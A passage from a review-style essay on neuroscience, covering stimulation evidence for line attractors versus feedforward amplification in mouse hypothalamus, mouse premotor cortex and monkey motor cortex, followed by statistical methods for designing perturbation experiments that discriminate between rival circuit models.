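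This is much better evidence for slow signalling than the simulation, which could show only that slow synapses were sufficient. But removing a receptor doesn't reveal which cells release the peptide. The peptide can carry the feedback in the model if the slow neurons release it onto one another, but if it comes from another area, it may act more like a switch that allows the neurons to sustain their activity. In *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) extend the line-attractor account to other internal states and treat its cellular and circuit mechanisms as open questions.

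### Outside input, single cells and chains

The pulses are strong evidence that the hypothalamus does not just copy a ramp from elsewhere. The experimenters chose when to deliver them, and there was no fight to watch, so an independent input would not be expected to step up after each one. The slow neurons must at least feed into whatever stores the signal. They may do so through a loop that includes another brain area, because neither the pulses nor the responses of unstimulated cells reveal the path between two neurons.

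Outside input probably still matters during a real fight. The speed at which x₁ ramped up was almost unrelated to the strength of the responses among slow neurons (r² = 0.01). Vinograd and colleagues suggest that input from other areas drives the ramp, while connections within the hypothalamus determine how slowly the activity decays.

The case against single-cell persistence is weaker. Activity in the unstimulated neurons shows that the cells influence one another, but a neuron that kept itself firing after a pulse would also keep exciting its neighbours. A better test would be to silence the stimulated neurons after the pulse and see whether the others stay active. The preferred model also relies partly on persistence within cells, since each synaptic effect lasts 20 seconds without feedback, and feedback with λ = 0.8 extends this fivefold. The evidence therefore favours a mixture of feedback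 between cells and persistence within them over persistence within single cells alone.

A feedforward chain is the hardest alternative to exclude, and the slow synapses make it more plausible. To hold a signal for 100 seconds, a chain would need about 1,000 stages if each lasted 0.1 seconds, but only about five if each lasted 20 seconds. The effects of pulses to neurons scattered through such a chain would add up, and the total would decline gradually as activity left the last stage.

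The density of connections doesn't rule out a chain either. In a chain, neurons influence only those further along, so at most half of all ordered pairs can show an effect, and the measured figure was 36%. Finding pairs of slow neurons that excite each other would count against a chain, because more than 80% of the neurons in this part of the hypothalamus are excitatory. It would not be conclusive, since strong inhibition from neighbouring areas could cancel the feedback between them. All the simulated networks had random connections within the subnetwork, so the modelling did not test a chain.

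### Inhibition during mating

The same laboratory pushed activity off a line attractor in freely moving female mice. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons that control sexual receptivity, in the same part of the hypothalamus. A model fitted to the activity of 15 females contained one slow latent variable, which ramped up over successive contacts with the male, peaked just before ejaculation and then dropped. Its average time constant was about 111 seconds, and the next slowest was 25 seconds. By this estimate, activity returns to the line only about four and a half times as fast as it drifts along it.

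In three females, the researchers inhibited the area with light for 10 seconds at a time during mating. At several positions along the line, the activity left the line while the light was on, then returned to the nearest point on it. The model predicted the path of the recovery even though the researchers had fitted it without data from the inhibition or the following 20 seconds.

The activity's return to the nearest point fits a normal line attractor better than a strongly non-normal one. But the light inhibited neurons indiscriminately, so it pushed activity in one direction that the researchers did not choose. The male was also still present, and a leaky population receiving steady input from his behaviour would have recovered to its earlier level too.

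Liu and colleagues addressed this objection by interrupting the male. They activated neurons in his hypothalamus that made him defensive, so he stopped mating and stayed away from the female for one to five minutes. Natural pauses in mating averaged only about 14 seconds. In four females, the slow latent still stayed high for minutes, so it does not need continued physical contact to persist. The female could still smell the male, but odour alone seems insufficient, because activity in the same cells was less persistent when the researchers confined him under a perforated cup than during free mating.

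The ramp also didn't depend only on the number of physical contacts. On some trials the male mated a great deal but the female was unreceptive, and the slow latent barely rose.

Hormones appear to change the flow field itself. In four females recorded over several days, the line-attractor score averaged 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive days, when the fitted model had a single resting state. Removing the ovaries abolished the line attractor, and hormone injections restored it.

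An unreceptive female might lack the line attractor, or she might have the same circuit but the male's signals don't reach it. The slow neurons' activity was less persistent on unreceptive days, which favours a change in the circuit. However, persistence was measured by the width of each neuron's autocorrelation, which would also shrink if the input that drives the ramp were missing. Stimulating the same slow neurons on both kinds of day would separate these explanations. On unreceptive days, the responses to the pulses should fade if the line attractor is gone, but still add up if only the input is missing.

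## Stimulation evidence for feedforward amplification in frontal and motor cortex

In the hypothalamus, the neurons that carried the slow signal most strongly were also the ones that shifted it when stimulated. In ALM, the premotor area in which mice prepare to lick, these two properties seem to belong to different neurons. Some neurons whose activity hardly differs between left and right appear to strongly influence which way the mouse licks, while others whose activity differs clearly have little influence. A feedforward mechanism predicts this, but it would be odd if the choice signal sustained itself.

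### Fewer than ten neurons at a time

Daie notes in an abstract for an *SCGB Global Postdoc/Student Meeting* that various circuit models could account for the existing recordings of short-term memory. To narrow them down, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann (2021) measured how neurons in ALM affect one another in mice that had to remember which way to lick after a delay. They first identified which choice each neuron was selective for, then used two-photon light to stimulate groups of fewer than ten neurons, seconds before the mouse responded.

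Stimulating each group of neurons with light changed the activity of a sparse set of other neurons within about 100 micrometres. Neurons with similar preferences were more likely to affect one another, and different groups affected different sets of cells. Responses in both the stimulated neurons and the others lasted for seconds after the light went off. The stimulation also biased the mouse's choice.

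Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann interpreted this as positive feedback. They suggested that ALM contains several recurrently connected modules, mixed together in the same tissue, each able to maintain its own activity.

Contrary to a simple version of this account, stimulating neurons that seemed to belong to one memory sometimes made the mouse do the opposite. Daie told Medical Xpress (2021) that this surprised him. The researchers could predict when it might happen from how the stimulation had changed the network as a whole. The preferences of the stimulated neurons alone therefore did not reliably predict the effect on behaviour.

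### A second reading of the same experiment

Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023) proposed a different mechanism in *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*. Using earlier recordings from ALM, they estimated how much a unit of activity in each direction of state space influences the choice. The difference between left and right trials was small in the early directions and grew as activity passed through later ones, while the estimated influence per unit of activity fell from large to small.

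A chain of three activity patterns behaves in the same way. In this example, each pattern leaks with a time constant of 1 and drives the next with strength 4:

x₁' = −x₁

x₂' = −x₂ + 4x₁

x₃' = −x₃ + 4x₂

At t = 0, the stimulus sets x₁ to +0.5 on right trials and −0.5 on left trials. The mouse licks right if x₃ is positive at t = 3. The table compares what each pattern encodes at t = 1 with what a push at that moment does.

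| Pattern | Difference between right and left trials at t = 1 | Change in x₃ at t = 3 after a push of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ (early) | 0.37 | 4.33 |
| x₂ (middle) | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| x₃ (late) | 2.94 | 0.14 |

On an undisturbed right trial, x₃ reaches 1.79. Lowering x₁ by 1 at t = 1 brings x₃ to −2.54, so the mouse licks left. Lowering x₃ by the same amount instead leaves it at 1.66, because most of the change decays while the earlier patterns keep driving x₃. In this circuit, the neurons whose activity differs most between left and right trials are the worst ones to stimulate, although a researcher looking for the best targets would probably choose them.

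The example also shows how stimulating a neuron can push the mouse towards the choice that the neuron doesn't prefer. Single neurons usually take part in several patterns. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 on x₃ and −0.3 on x₁ is 2.5 units more active on right trials than on left trials at t = 1, so it prefers right. If the patterns are orthogonal, raising its activity by 1 adds 0.9 to x₃ and subtracts 0.3 from x₁. The decrease in x₁ is amplified along the chain, and x₃ ends up 1.18 lower at t = 3, which pushes the mouse towards left. Daie and colleagues predicted such reversed effects for a large proportion of the selective neurons in ALM.

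The team had estimated influence from undisturbed recordings, in which an outside input could have produced the same sequence, so they went back to the photostimulation data from 2021. Light-evoked activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones in sequence and predictably biased the choice.

This is much better evidence for a feedforward mechanism than the lasting responses alone, which a line attractor or a chain could produce. With symmetric feedback, a lasting displacement should stay in the pattern that sustains it instead of moving through a sequence. But the groups of neurons in the 2021 experiment were chosen before this analysis, so they were not selected to lie along an early or a late direction. A stricter test would choose one group along each direction and check that early activity evokes late activity but not the reverse, since feedback running both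 ways would produce both effects.

*Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a seminar abstract on optogenetic work in the same kind of task, uses the term "dimension-specific computation" for the general case in which a small change along one dimension of population activity can matter more to the computation than a large change along another.

### Pushes in a fitted network

Perturbing an animal's neurons along every direction that might matter would take a great many experiments. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, fitted artificial networks to recordings from ALM and perturbed those networks instead. All the perturbations described in this part were made in the fitted networks, not in mice.

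The recordings came from 28 mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and licked left or right. Pooling the sessions gave 7,884 neurons, and the researchers trained separate networks for the 3,640 in the left hemisphere and the 4,244 in the right. Each unit in a network stood for one recorded neuron. Its connections had the form

J = U A Uᵀ

where the columns of U are a small number of orthogonal patterns of activity across the neurons, and the entries of A specify how these patterns drive one another.

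Training aligned three of the patterns with coding dimensions, which are directions in the data that separate the two tones, the two upcoming choices and the two licking movements. Training could shape the remaining patterns, called residual dimensions, in any way that helped the network reproduce the average activity on correct left and right trials.

Networks with only the three coding dimensions explained nearly 90% of the variance, but their coding dimensions pointed about 80 degrees away from those in the data. Adding residual dimensions greatly improved the alignment, although it raised the explained variance only to 97%. Networks with 10 to 12 dimensions in total best predicted trials left out of training, and the researchers concentrated on networks with 10.

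They then pushed the networks' activity during the delay, usually for 100 milliseconds, and let the networks run without a go cue to see which choice they reached. The effect of pushes along the choice dimension usually decayed, and the activity returned to its original path. The effect of pushes along a few of the residual dimensions grew and switched the activity to the other choice. Each of these few dimensions accounted for only 1 to 4% of the variance. Random pushes of similar size outside the 10 dimensions had no effect on the choice.

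The choice dimension became more sensitive late in the delay, so perturbing it only at the end would give a different impression from perturbing it early.

Because experimenters stimulate neurons rather than dimensions, the researchers also drove groups of units. Driving the 20 to 30 units with the largest weights on an influential residual dimension abolished the separation between left and right trials and flipped the network's choice. Driving the units with the largest weights on the choice dimension reduced the separation only while the input lasted, even though these units were more active (14 spikes per second, compared with 4 for the residual units) and their rates differed more between left and right trials (by 15 spikes per second, compared with 0.3).

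The cause was the matrix A, which was strongly non-normal. Its Henrici index, which measures non-normality from 0 (a normal matrix) to 1 (a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero, like a pure chain), averaged 0.78. The inputs that the network amplified most lay mainly along residual dimensions.

### How well the model matches the mice

Like Daie and colleagues' 2023 analysis, the fitted networks support the central point that weakly selective activity can control the choice. The two results are not fully independent, because both analyses use recordings from ALM and infer influence from how activity normally unfolds, and Daie took part in both.

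The fit may also be unreliable because the networks were trained without perturbed trials, and a strong push along a residual dimension can take the activity far from any recorded state. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found similar results across hemispheres, random starting points and numbers of dimensions, so they are unlikely to be an accident of training. But all the networks use the same equations and could share the same error.

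They note that partial recordings tend to produce false line attractors, as Qian and colleagues showed, whereas their own fits remained strongly non-normal. They take this as a sign that their model has about the right number of dimensions. That seems fair, but avoiding one known error does not show that the model correctly predicts the effect of a perturbation.

The 2021 experiment only partly fits the model. Stimulating fewer than ten neurons changed the mice's choices, and the selectivity of the perturbed population predicted the bias. In the fitted networks, however, perturbing up to 30 of the most choice-selective units had little lasting effect. This difference may be because the perturbed population in the mice included cells that the light affected only indirectly, and because these cells also carried activity along influential dimensions. To check this, an experimenter would have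 to fit the model to one mouse, use the fit to choose weakly and strongly selective neurons, and stimulate both groups in that mouse with equal strength.

The mice's spontaneous errors provide some further evidence. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted a network to one session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons, giving each trial its own small constant input. A decoder could use these inputs to tell correct trials from errors, with 91% accuracy for one lick direction and 93% for the other. Such inputs did not consistently produce errors in the network when they were confined to the coding dimensions, but did when they had a larger residual component.

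The decoding accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because training adjusted the inputs to reproduce each trial's activity along the choice dimension, so the inputs were bound to contain some information about the choice. The comparison between coding and residual inputs is more useful, though it too relies on perturbing the model.

In another model, the researchers connected the ALM network to 1,932 recorded neurons in the thalamus. Pushing the model thalamus along its choice dimension again had little effect on the choice signal in ALM, but pushing it along some residual dimensions disrupted that signal. Silencing the real thalamus stops nearly all activity in ALM, so researchers can't use silencing to tell which thalamic signals matter for the choice. They could test this by stimulating weakly selective thalamic neurons instead.

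### Light and electric current in monkey motor cortex

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) studied two macaques that waited for a cue and then reached towards one of four targets. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers excited neurons in the premotor or primary motor cortex with 200 milliseconds of light while recording the cells around the fibre.

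The study was designed to distinguish three accounts of motor cortex. In a reservoir network, the circuit can generate patterns in many dimensions, so most perturbations should set off long and complicated responses. In a subspace-structured network, activity along only a few dimensions drives later activity, so only perturbations along those dimensions should last. In a path-following network, outside input determines the trajectory, so every perturbation should fade quickly.

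The light displaced the activity by more than the greatest distance between any two states visited on unstimulated trials, and the displacement had a larger component within the space of normal reaching activity than a random push would have. But the displacement faded rapidly once the light went off. The monkeys' reaches did not change, except that they started slightly later when the light hit premotor cortex at the moment of the cue.

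The rapid decay is evidence against a reservoir, at least one like the representative model that O'Shea and colleagues simulated for comparison. It was also unexpected under the subspace account. A linear model fitted only to unstimulated trials predicted that the displacement would fade slowly, because normal activity in the same space changes slowly.

Two units are enough to reproduce this mistake:

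x' = −x

y' = −11y + 20x

During normal activity, y settles at twice the value of x and then fades with it, so y looks like a slow variable and varies more than x does. But only 0.4% of a push of 1 on y remains after half a time unit, because y follows x and does not hold a value on its own. The push lies mostly along the direction in which the activity normally varies, so a model that treats this whole direction as slow would predict that 54% remains. A push of 1 on x would still be at 0.61 after the same time and would have raised y by 1.2.

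When O'Shea and colleagues included the stimulated trials in the fit, the linear model reproduced both the slow reaching activity and the fast recovery. The fitted model had non-normal dynamics, in which the directions that vary most differ from the directions that drive later activity. In a summary thread, O'Shea called the former the "task activity space" and the latter the "task dynamics space".

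The light stimulation could not rule out path-following, because a network that tracks an outside input would also have recovered quickly. The researchers tested path-following with electrical microstimulation, which altered the monkeys' reaches to varying degrees and produced longer and more complicated neural responses than the light did. A path-following network should not respond this way. However, electric current also excites axons passing through the tissue, so disturbed inputs may have caused some of the lasting response. The evidence against path-following is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence against a reservoir.

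The two kinds of stimulation also affected neural activity differently. The light added the same displacement whichever reach the monkey was preparing or making, so the differences between reaches stayed intact. The current distorted those differences, and the size of the distortion correlated with the effect on the reach. *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states*, an earlier conference abstract from the same team, describes the distortion as a contraction. For example, if the states for two reaches are 2 units apart, adding the same displacement to both leaves them 2 units apart, while a contraction might bring them to within 1 unit of each other and make the reaches harder to tell apart.

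In these results, as in those from ALM, a direction with large task-related activity can have little influence on what happens next. Daie and colleagues think that amplification builds the choice signal in mice, whereas O'Shea and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' cortex contains strong non-normal amplification but that the dynamics used for reaching lie in directions where it does little harm. The monkey results are therefore good evidence for non-normal dynamics in motor cortex but provide little support for a feedforward chain.

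### Amplification followed by a choice between attractors

A circuit could amplify a weak signal early in the delay and settle into a discrete attractor later. This would reconcile the feedforward account of ALM with the silencing experiments, in which activity moved to one of two end points. When Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues withheld the go cue from their fitted networks, the activity passed through about 10 dimensions and then settled in one of two stable states, one for each choice.

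The bistable rule from earlier sections needs only one extra term to do this. Let z be the choice signal and y a weak early pattern that drives it:

z' = z − z³ + 5y

y' = −y

On a right trial, z starts at 0 and y at 0.1. The early pattern soon disappears, but by then it has set z moving towards +1, where z stays. The table gives the final value of z after a push of −0.2.

| What the push changes | At the start of the delay | At t = 5 |
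| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice signal, z | +1 | +1 |
| Early pattern, y | −1 | +1 |

Only the early push on y flips the choice. When the push instead hits z at the start, y is still there to correct it. Late in the delay, z is in its attractor and neither push takes it past the threshold. (This example doesn't reproduce the fitted networks' growing sensitivity along the choice dimension, since here z is easier to flip at the start than at the end.)

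This mechanism would also explain why Inagaki's group occasionally saw a complete switch after broad silencing, which shifts many dimensions at once and so can push the activity past the threshold. It suggests another reason why the choice signal recovers so well after a disturbance. In the three-stage chain above, x₃ still reaches 89% of its normal value at t = 3 after being reset to zero at t = 1, although the chain's only attractor is silence. Recovery of the choice signal is therefore weak evidence for an attractor if the disturbance spared upstream activity.

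Work on prefrontal cortex suggests something similar. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding in the prefrontal cortex*, Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) found that activity quickly leaves the most amplifying directions, passes through intermediate ones, and slowly enters the most persistent ones later in the delay. Late in the delay, activity avoided the amplifying directions more than it did in most of their models, but networks with strong feedforward connections reproduced this avoidance. Ritter and Chadwick argue that neither pure attractor models nor pure feedforward models can explain how memory activity changes during a delay, and they discuss a hybrid with transient amplification as one alternative.

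### Evidence that would count against it

The simplest way to tell an attractor from a feedforward chain is to lengthen the delay. In the three-stage chain, the difference between right and left trials in x₃ falls from 3.58 at t = 3 to 0.71 at t = 6, whereas in the bistable example the choice signal stays at +1 or −1 indefinitely. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report that on trials where mice had to wait 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, activity along the choice dimension had levelled off by 1.2 seconds, which favours an attractor over a short chain. However, a chain with a few more stages could probably bridge the extra 0.6 seconds, and activity could still be changing in other dimensions while the choice signal is level. If the activity kept passing through new patterns or faded over several seconds, the claim that it collapses into attractors would be wrong.

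If ALM has only two stable states late in the delay, any push too small to switch the choice should fade, but Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann saw responses that lasted for seconds after they stimulated small groups of neurons. Averaging across trials could explain this. If the stimulation flips 10% of trials from +1 to −1, the average shifts by 0.2 and stays there, although no single trial has settled at an intermediate value. Comparing only trials with the same final choice would test this explanation. Responses that persist even then would suggest either many stable states, as in the proposal of independent modules, or a direction in which activity decays slowly within each choice.

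Alternatively, mice may use different mechanisms in different tasks. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues note that the evidence for discrete attractors came from tasks with unpredictable delays, while artificial networks trained with a fixed delay tend to develop non-normal dynamics. Amplification and attractors might then never occur together in one animal. Researchers could test this by training the same mice with both fixed and unpredictable delays and stimulating the same weakly selective neurons early in the delay. If a single mechanism combines amplification and attractors, the stimulation should bias the choice in both tasks, and the activity should then settle into one of two states. If the stimulation biases the choice only when the delay is fixed, and the activity settles into one of two states only when the delay varies, the results would favour two mechanisms.

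## Choosing the perturbation that best separates rival models

An experimenter who can aim light at individual neurons has far more perturbations to choose from than there is time to try. Statisticians have studied how to choose among experiments since the 1960s, in a field called optimal experimental design for model discrimination. The experimenter writes down the rival models and works out what each predicts for every experiment the equipment allows. The experimenter then uses a formula to score how well each experiment would separate the models, and runs the one with the highest score.

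### Testing where the predictions differ

The basic rule is to run the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. For two models with predictions f₁ and f₂, this is the experiment that maximizes (f₁ − f₂)². Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, trace the rule to a 1965 proposal by Hunter and Reiner.

The leaky unit and the integrator from earlier follow the same path when undisturbed. After a push of 0.2, the integrator keeps the whole displacement, while the leaky unit's displacement decays as 0.2e^(−t). The predicted displacements are equal at the moment of the push and differ by 0.173 two time units later.

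The number of trials needed depends on the noise. Suppose each measurement has a random Gaussian error with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Each trial multiplies the odds between the models by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measured value under one model divided by its probability under the other. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the true model by

(f₁ − f₂)² / (2σ²)

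per trial. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1.

Measuring two time units after the push gives 0.173² / 0.02, or 1.5 nats per trial. If the models start out equally likely, two trials give odds of about 20 to 1. Measuring only 0.1 time units after the push gives 0.018 nats per trial, so reaching the same odds takes about 165 trials. Unperturbed trials give 0 nats because the two models' predictions are identical.

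These are averages, and noise will make two trials favour the wrong model about 11% of the time. The calculation also assumes that all the noise is in the measurement. Noise inside the circuit would repeatedly perturb the activity by small amounts, so unperturbed trials would also carry some information about which model is right.

### How much an experiment is expected to tell

Hunter and Reiner's score does not account for how certain each prediction is. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, proposed a sequential procedure that does. The experimenter gives each model a probability p and measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p ln p. For two equally likely models this is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it falls to zero when one model is certain. The best experiment is the one expected to reduce entropy the most.

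That expected drop is also the mutual information between the model and the outcome. If gᵢ is the distribution of outcomes that model i predicts, and H is the entropy of a distribution, the mutual information is

H(Σ pᵢ gᵢ) − Σ pᵢ H(gᵢ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome when we don't know which model is true. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we did know. An experiment scores highly if its outcome is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew the true model.

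This quantity has no exact formula even when all the predictions are Gaussian, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it. For two models with the same noise, the bound is p₁p₂(f₁ − f₂)²/σ². The table compares the criteria for the leaky unit and the integrator, again with equal starting probabilities and a measurement noise of 0.1. All scores are in nats per trial.

| Experiment | Difference in predictions | Average change in log odds | Box–Hill bound | Mutual information |
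| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No perturbation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push of 0.2, measured 0.1 units later | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Push of 0.2, measured 2 units later | 0.173 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Push of 0.4, measured 2 units later | 0.346 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Clamp at 0 from t = 1 to t = 2, measured at t = 5 | 0.82 | 34 | 17 | 0.69 |

All the criteria rank these experiments in the same order, with the largest perturbation first. Since strong perturbations can distort the dynamics, designers usually limit their strength or subtract a penalty for it from the score.

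The Box–Hill upper bound for the clamp is 17 nats, although the most we can gain is 0.69 nats. This looseness does no harm with two models. With several, a huge value for one pair can dominate the total even if the data have almost ruled out both models in the pair, as Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) point out in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*. They also find it odd to maximise an upper bound instead of a lower one.

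The alternative is to estimate the mutual information by simulation, but according to Olofsson and colleagues, finding the next experiment by exhaustive simulation can take days or weeks even for small problems. They instead replace the usual entropy with a related measure that has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions.

Meeter and colleagues also simulated the search for one biased coin, which landed heads 45% of the time, among fair coins. With 3 coins, choosing which coin to flip by Box and Hill's criterion took 1,518 flips on average, compared with 2,695 for choosing at random. With 12 coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. An undirected experiment uses more trials on comparisons that no longer matter as the number of hypotheses grows.

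### Refitting the rival model

The example so far assumes that the experimenter knows how far the light pushes the activity, which is rarely true. Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion of 1975, T-optimality, allows for such unknowns by refitting the rival model to every proposed experiment. As *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains, the designer treats one model as true, with fixed parameters θ̄₁, and looks for the design that maximises the smallest deviation the other model can achieve:

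T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [η₁(xᵢ, θ̄₁) − η₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]²

Here ξ is the design, a list of experimental conditions xᵢ with the share wᵢ of measurements taken under each. The functions η₁ and η₂ are the two models' predictions, and θ₂ denotes the rival model's free parameters.

Suppose the leaky unit is the true model and the rival is an integrator that received a push of unknown size. If every measurement comes two time units after the push, an integrator with a push of 0.027 fits perfectly. T is then zero, and the experiment that gave odds of 20 to 1 in two trials can no longer tell the models apart.

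Measuring each trial twice, immediately after the push and two time units later, solves this problem. The leaky unit predicts 0.2 and then 0.027, while an integrator must predict the same value both times. The integrator's best fit is 0.114, which leaves a misfit of 0.75 nats per trial, so four trials are enough for odds of about 20 to 1.

The T-optimality score depends on the parameters assumed for the true model, so statisticians call the resulting designs "locally" optimal. If the leak is ten times slower than the designer assumed, the same pair of measurements gives only 0.033 nats, and the experiment needs about 91 trials instead of four. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) develops a version that uses a range of possible parameter values instead of a single guess. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* also considers a worst-case version, but warns that even locally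 optimal designs are extremely hard to find except for very simple models.

| Criterion | What the designer maximises | Treatment of unknown parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter–Reiner | Squared difference between predictions | Fixed at the current best estimates |
| Box–Hill | Upper bound on the expected drop in entropy | Their uncertainty widens each model's predicted range of outcomes |
| T-optimality | Smallest difference after refitting the rival | Fixed in one model, free in the other |
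| Mutual information | Expected drop in entropy | Averaged over, weighted by probability |

The usual way to widen the predicted range in the Box–Hill criterion is to multiply a parameter's uncertainty by the slope of the prediction with respect to that parameter. For instance, if the leak rate is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the leaky unit's prediction two time units after the push has an extra spread of 0.027, which is small next to the measurement noise of 0.1.

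### Estimating parameters is a different task

Much of the theory of experimental design is about measuring the parameters of a single model precisely, but an experiment that does this well can be poor for choosing between models.

Measuring the leaky unit one time unit after the push gives the most information about its leak rate, because the prediction is most sensitive to the leak rate then. To distinguish the leaky unit from an integrator, it is best to measure as late as possible, when the leaky unit has lost the whole push. Measuring at five time units gives 1.97 nats for distinguishing the two, close to the maximum of 2, but about 120 times less information about the leak rate than measuring at one.

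The conflict also arises in more general settings. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) shows that when one linear model is a special case of another, T-optimal designs usually test too few distinct conditions to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. Some criteria are meant for both discrimination and parameter estimation, but Olofsson and colleagues report that these criteria tend to do worse at discrimination.

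Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, compared the two tasks using models of a growing cell population. In one model, cells divide and die:

C' = 0.45C(1 − C/3900) − 0.15C

In the other, they divide more slowly and never die:

C' = 0.3C(1 − C/2600)

Multiplying out the brackets shows that these are the same equation, so no undisturbed experiment can separate them. A toxin that adds the same amount to both death rates doesn't help either, because the equations stay equal. But if removing nutrients lowers both carrying capacities (3900 and 2600) by 1200, the first population settles at 1800 and the second at 1400.

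Liu and colleagues calculated the best time course for this intervention in a 25-hour experiment, including a penalty for using it. To tell the models apart, it is best to leave the cells alone for about 9.5 hours and then apply the intervention at full strength until shortly before the end. To estimate the parameters of one model, it is better to split the data between periods with and without the intervention.

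The result depends heavily on how the intervention acts. If the toxin multiplies the death rate instead of adding to it, it separates the models, because the second has a death rate of zero and only the first changes. Loss of nutrients no longer separates them if it scales both carrying capacities by the same factor. Similarly, in neural experiments, a design calculated for light that adds to a neuron's activity may be useless if the light scales that activity instead.

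Many laboratories can only switch a stimulus on or off. In the nutrient example, the best on–off schedule scored less than 1% below the best continuously varying one. When the intervention sped up cell division instead, the on–off schedule scored 28% lower.

### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

For linear models of a circuit, the best direction for a push can be calculated directly. Let e^(Jt) be the matrix that carries a displacement forward by a time t. If the rivals have matrices J₁ and J₂, a push d makes their predictions differ by

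(e^(J₁t) − e^(J₂t)) d

The best push of a given size is along the direction that this difference matrix stretches most. For the coupled and uncoupled networks described earlier, that is a push on y alone, while a push on x gives no information. If the rival models differ in their response to only one direction among 1,000 neurons, a push in a random direction gives on average a thousandth of the information of the best push of the same size.

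To use this formula, the experimenter needs rough estimates of both matrices. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to get such estimates with fewer trials. It used recordings of 500 to 700 neurons at a time in mouse motor cortex, with about 2,000 trials in each 25-minute session. On each trial, holographic stimulation activated a group of 10 to 20 randomly chosen neurons for 150 milliseconds.

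The goal was to estimate a matrix H that gives every neuron's total response to any pattern of stimulation. H seemed to have low rank, so only a few stimulation directions affect the population, and the others produce no response to learn from. The algorithm therefore uses half its trials on the directions that seem most effective so far and spreads the other half over all directions, in case the current estimate is wrong.

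Wagenmaker and colleagues first tested the algorithm on models fitted to the recordings. In three of the four datasets, it needed between half and two thirds as many trials as random or uniform stimulation to reach the same accuracy. They then let it choose the order in which to read the real trials. In the best cases it needed about half as many trials as a random order to predict responses to new patterns equally well, and in the worst cases it did no better. The reduction might be larger in a live experiment, since the recordings limited the algorithm to 100 stimulation patterns, but nobody has shown this yet.

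This design is for estimation, because it aims to measure every entry of H accurately, whether or not the rival mechanisms predict different values for it. It also suits circuits whose activity returns quickly to baseline, since the total response is finite only if the activity does return. In a perfect line attractor, the total response would keep growing for as long as the experimenter measured. To compare a line attractor with a chain, the experimenter would do better to fit the full time course and then choose pushes with the difference matrix above.

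### Designed inputs in cell biology

Cell-signalling researchers have used experiments designed to discriminate between models for longer than neuroscientists. They often have several reaction schemes that fit the existing data, and can observe only a few of the molecules involved. In *Stimulus Design for Model Selection and Validation in Cell Signaling*, Apgar, Toettcher and colleagues (2008) developed a method for designing time-varying stimuli so that models with different reaction mechanisms respond differently.

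Unknown parameters are the main obstacle here too. *A model invalidation-based approach for elucidating biological signalling pathways*, a 2009 study of how the bacterium *R. sphaeroides* steers towards chemicals, picked one typical set of parameters for each candidate pathway and designed an experiment to tell the resulting models apart. It then simulated the experiment with many random parameter values to check that it still told them apart. Flassig and Sundmacher (2012), in *Optimal design of stimulus experiments for robust discrimination of biochemical reaction networks*, included this variation in the design by comparing the whole range of responses each model could produce.

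Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, used such a design during a live recording. They compared models of the light-sensitive protein channelrhodopsin that have three, four and six molecular states. In each round, the program fits two models to the latest data, calculates the light signal for which the models' predicted currents differ most, and delivers it to the cell. A penalty discourages signals similar to the last five, because the program can otherwise keep repeating nearly the same test.

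The standard test for this protein is a single pulse of constant light. In a simulation where the three-state model was true, the four-state model fitted the response to such a pulse just as well as the three-state model. After several rounds with designed signals, the four-state model no longer fitted the responses as well.

In living cells, the four-state model predicted the current better than either rival. Rapidly changing light distinguished it from the six-state model, probably because channels in the six-state model must pass through an intermediate state before they open. The program had fitted the parameters before each new signal, so these were true predictions. But the evidence comes from two recordings, one of which ended early when the researchers lost the cell.

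That shorter recording also shows that signals designed to separate one pair of models may not separate another. Pagnier and colleagues had designed its signals to separate the three-state and four-state models, and the six-state model predicted the responses as well as the four-state model did. In simulations where the six-state model was true, the average errors of the four-state and six-state models were 0.725 and 0.718, with standard deviations above 1.2. Pagnier and colleagues count this as a correct identification, but the two models performed about equally well.

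The calculations must also be fast enough to finish while the cell is alive. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) does most of the computation before the experiment by training a neural network. During the experiment, the network chooses each input from the results so far. The method assumes that the equations are known and only the parameters are uncertain, so it would need a different objective to choose between mechanisms. Pagnier and colleagues decided against training in advance because it requires good initial parameter estimates.

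### Varying the strength and timing of pulses

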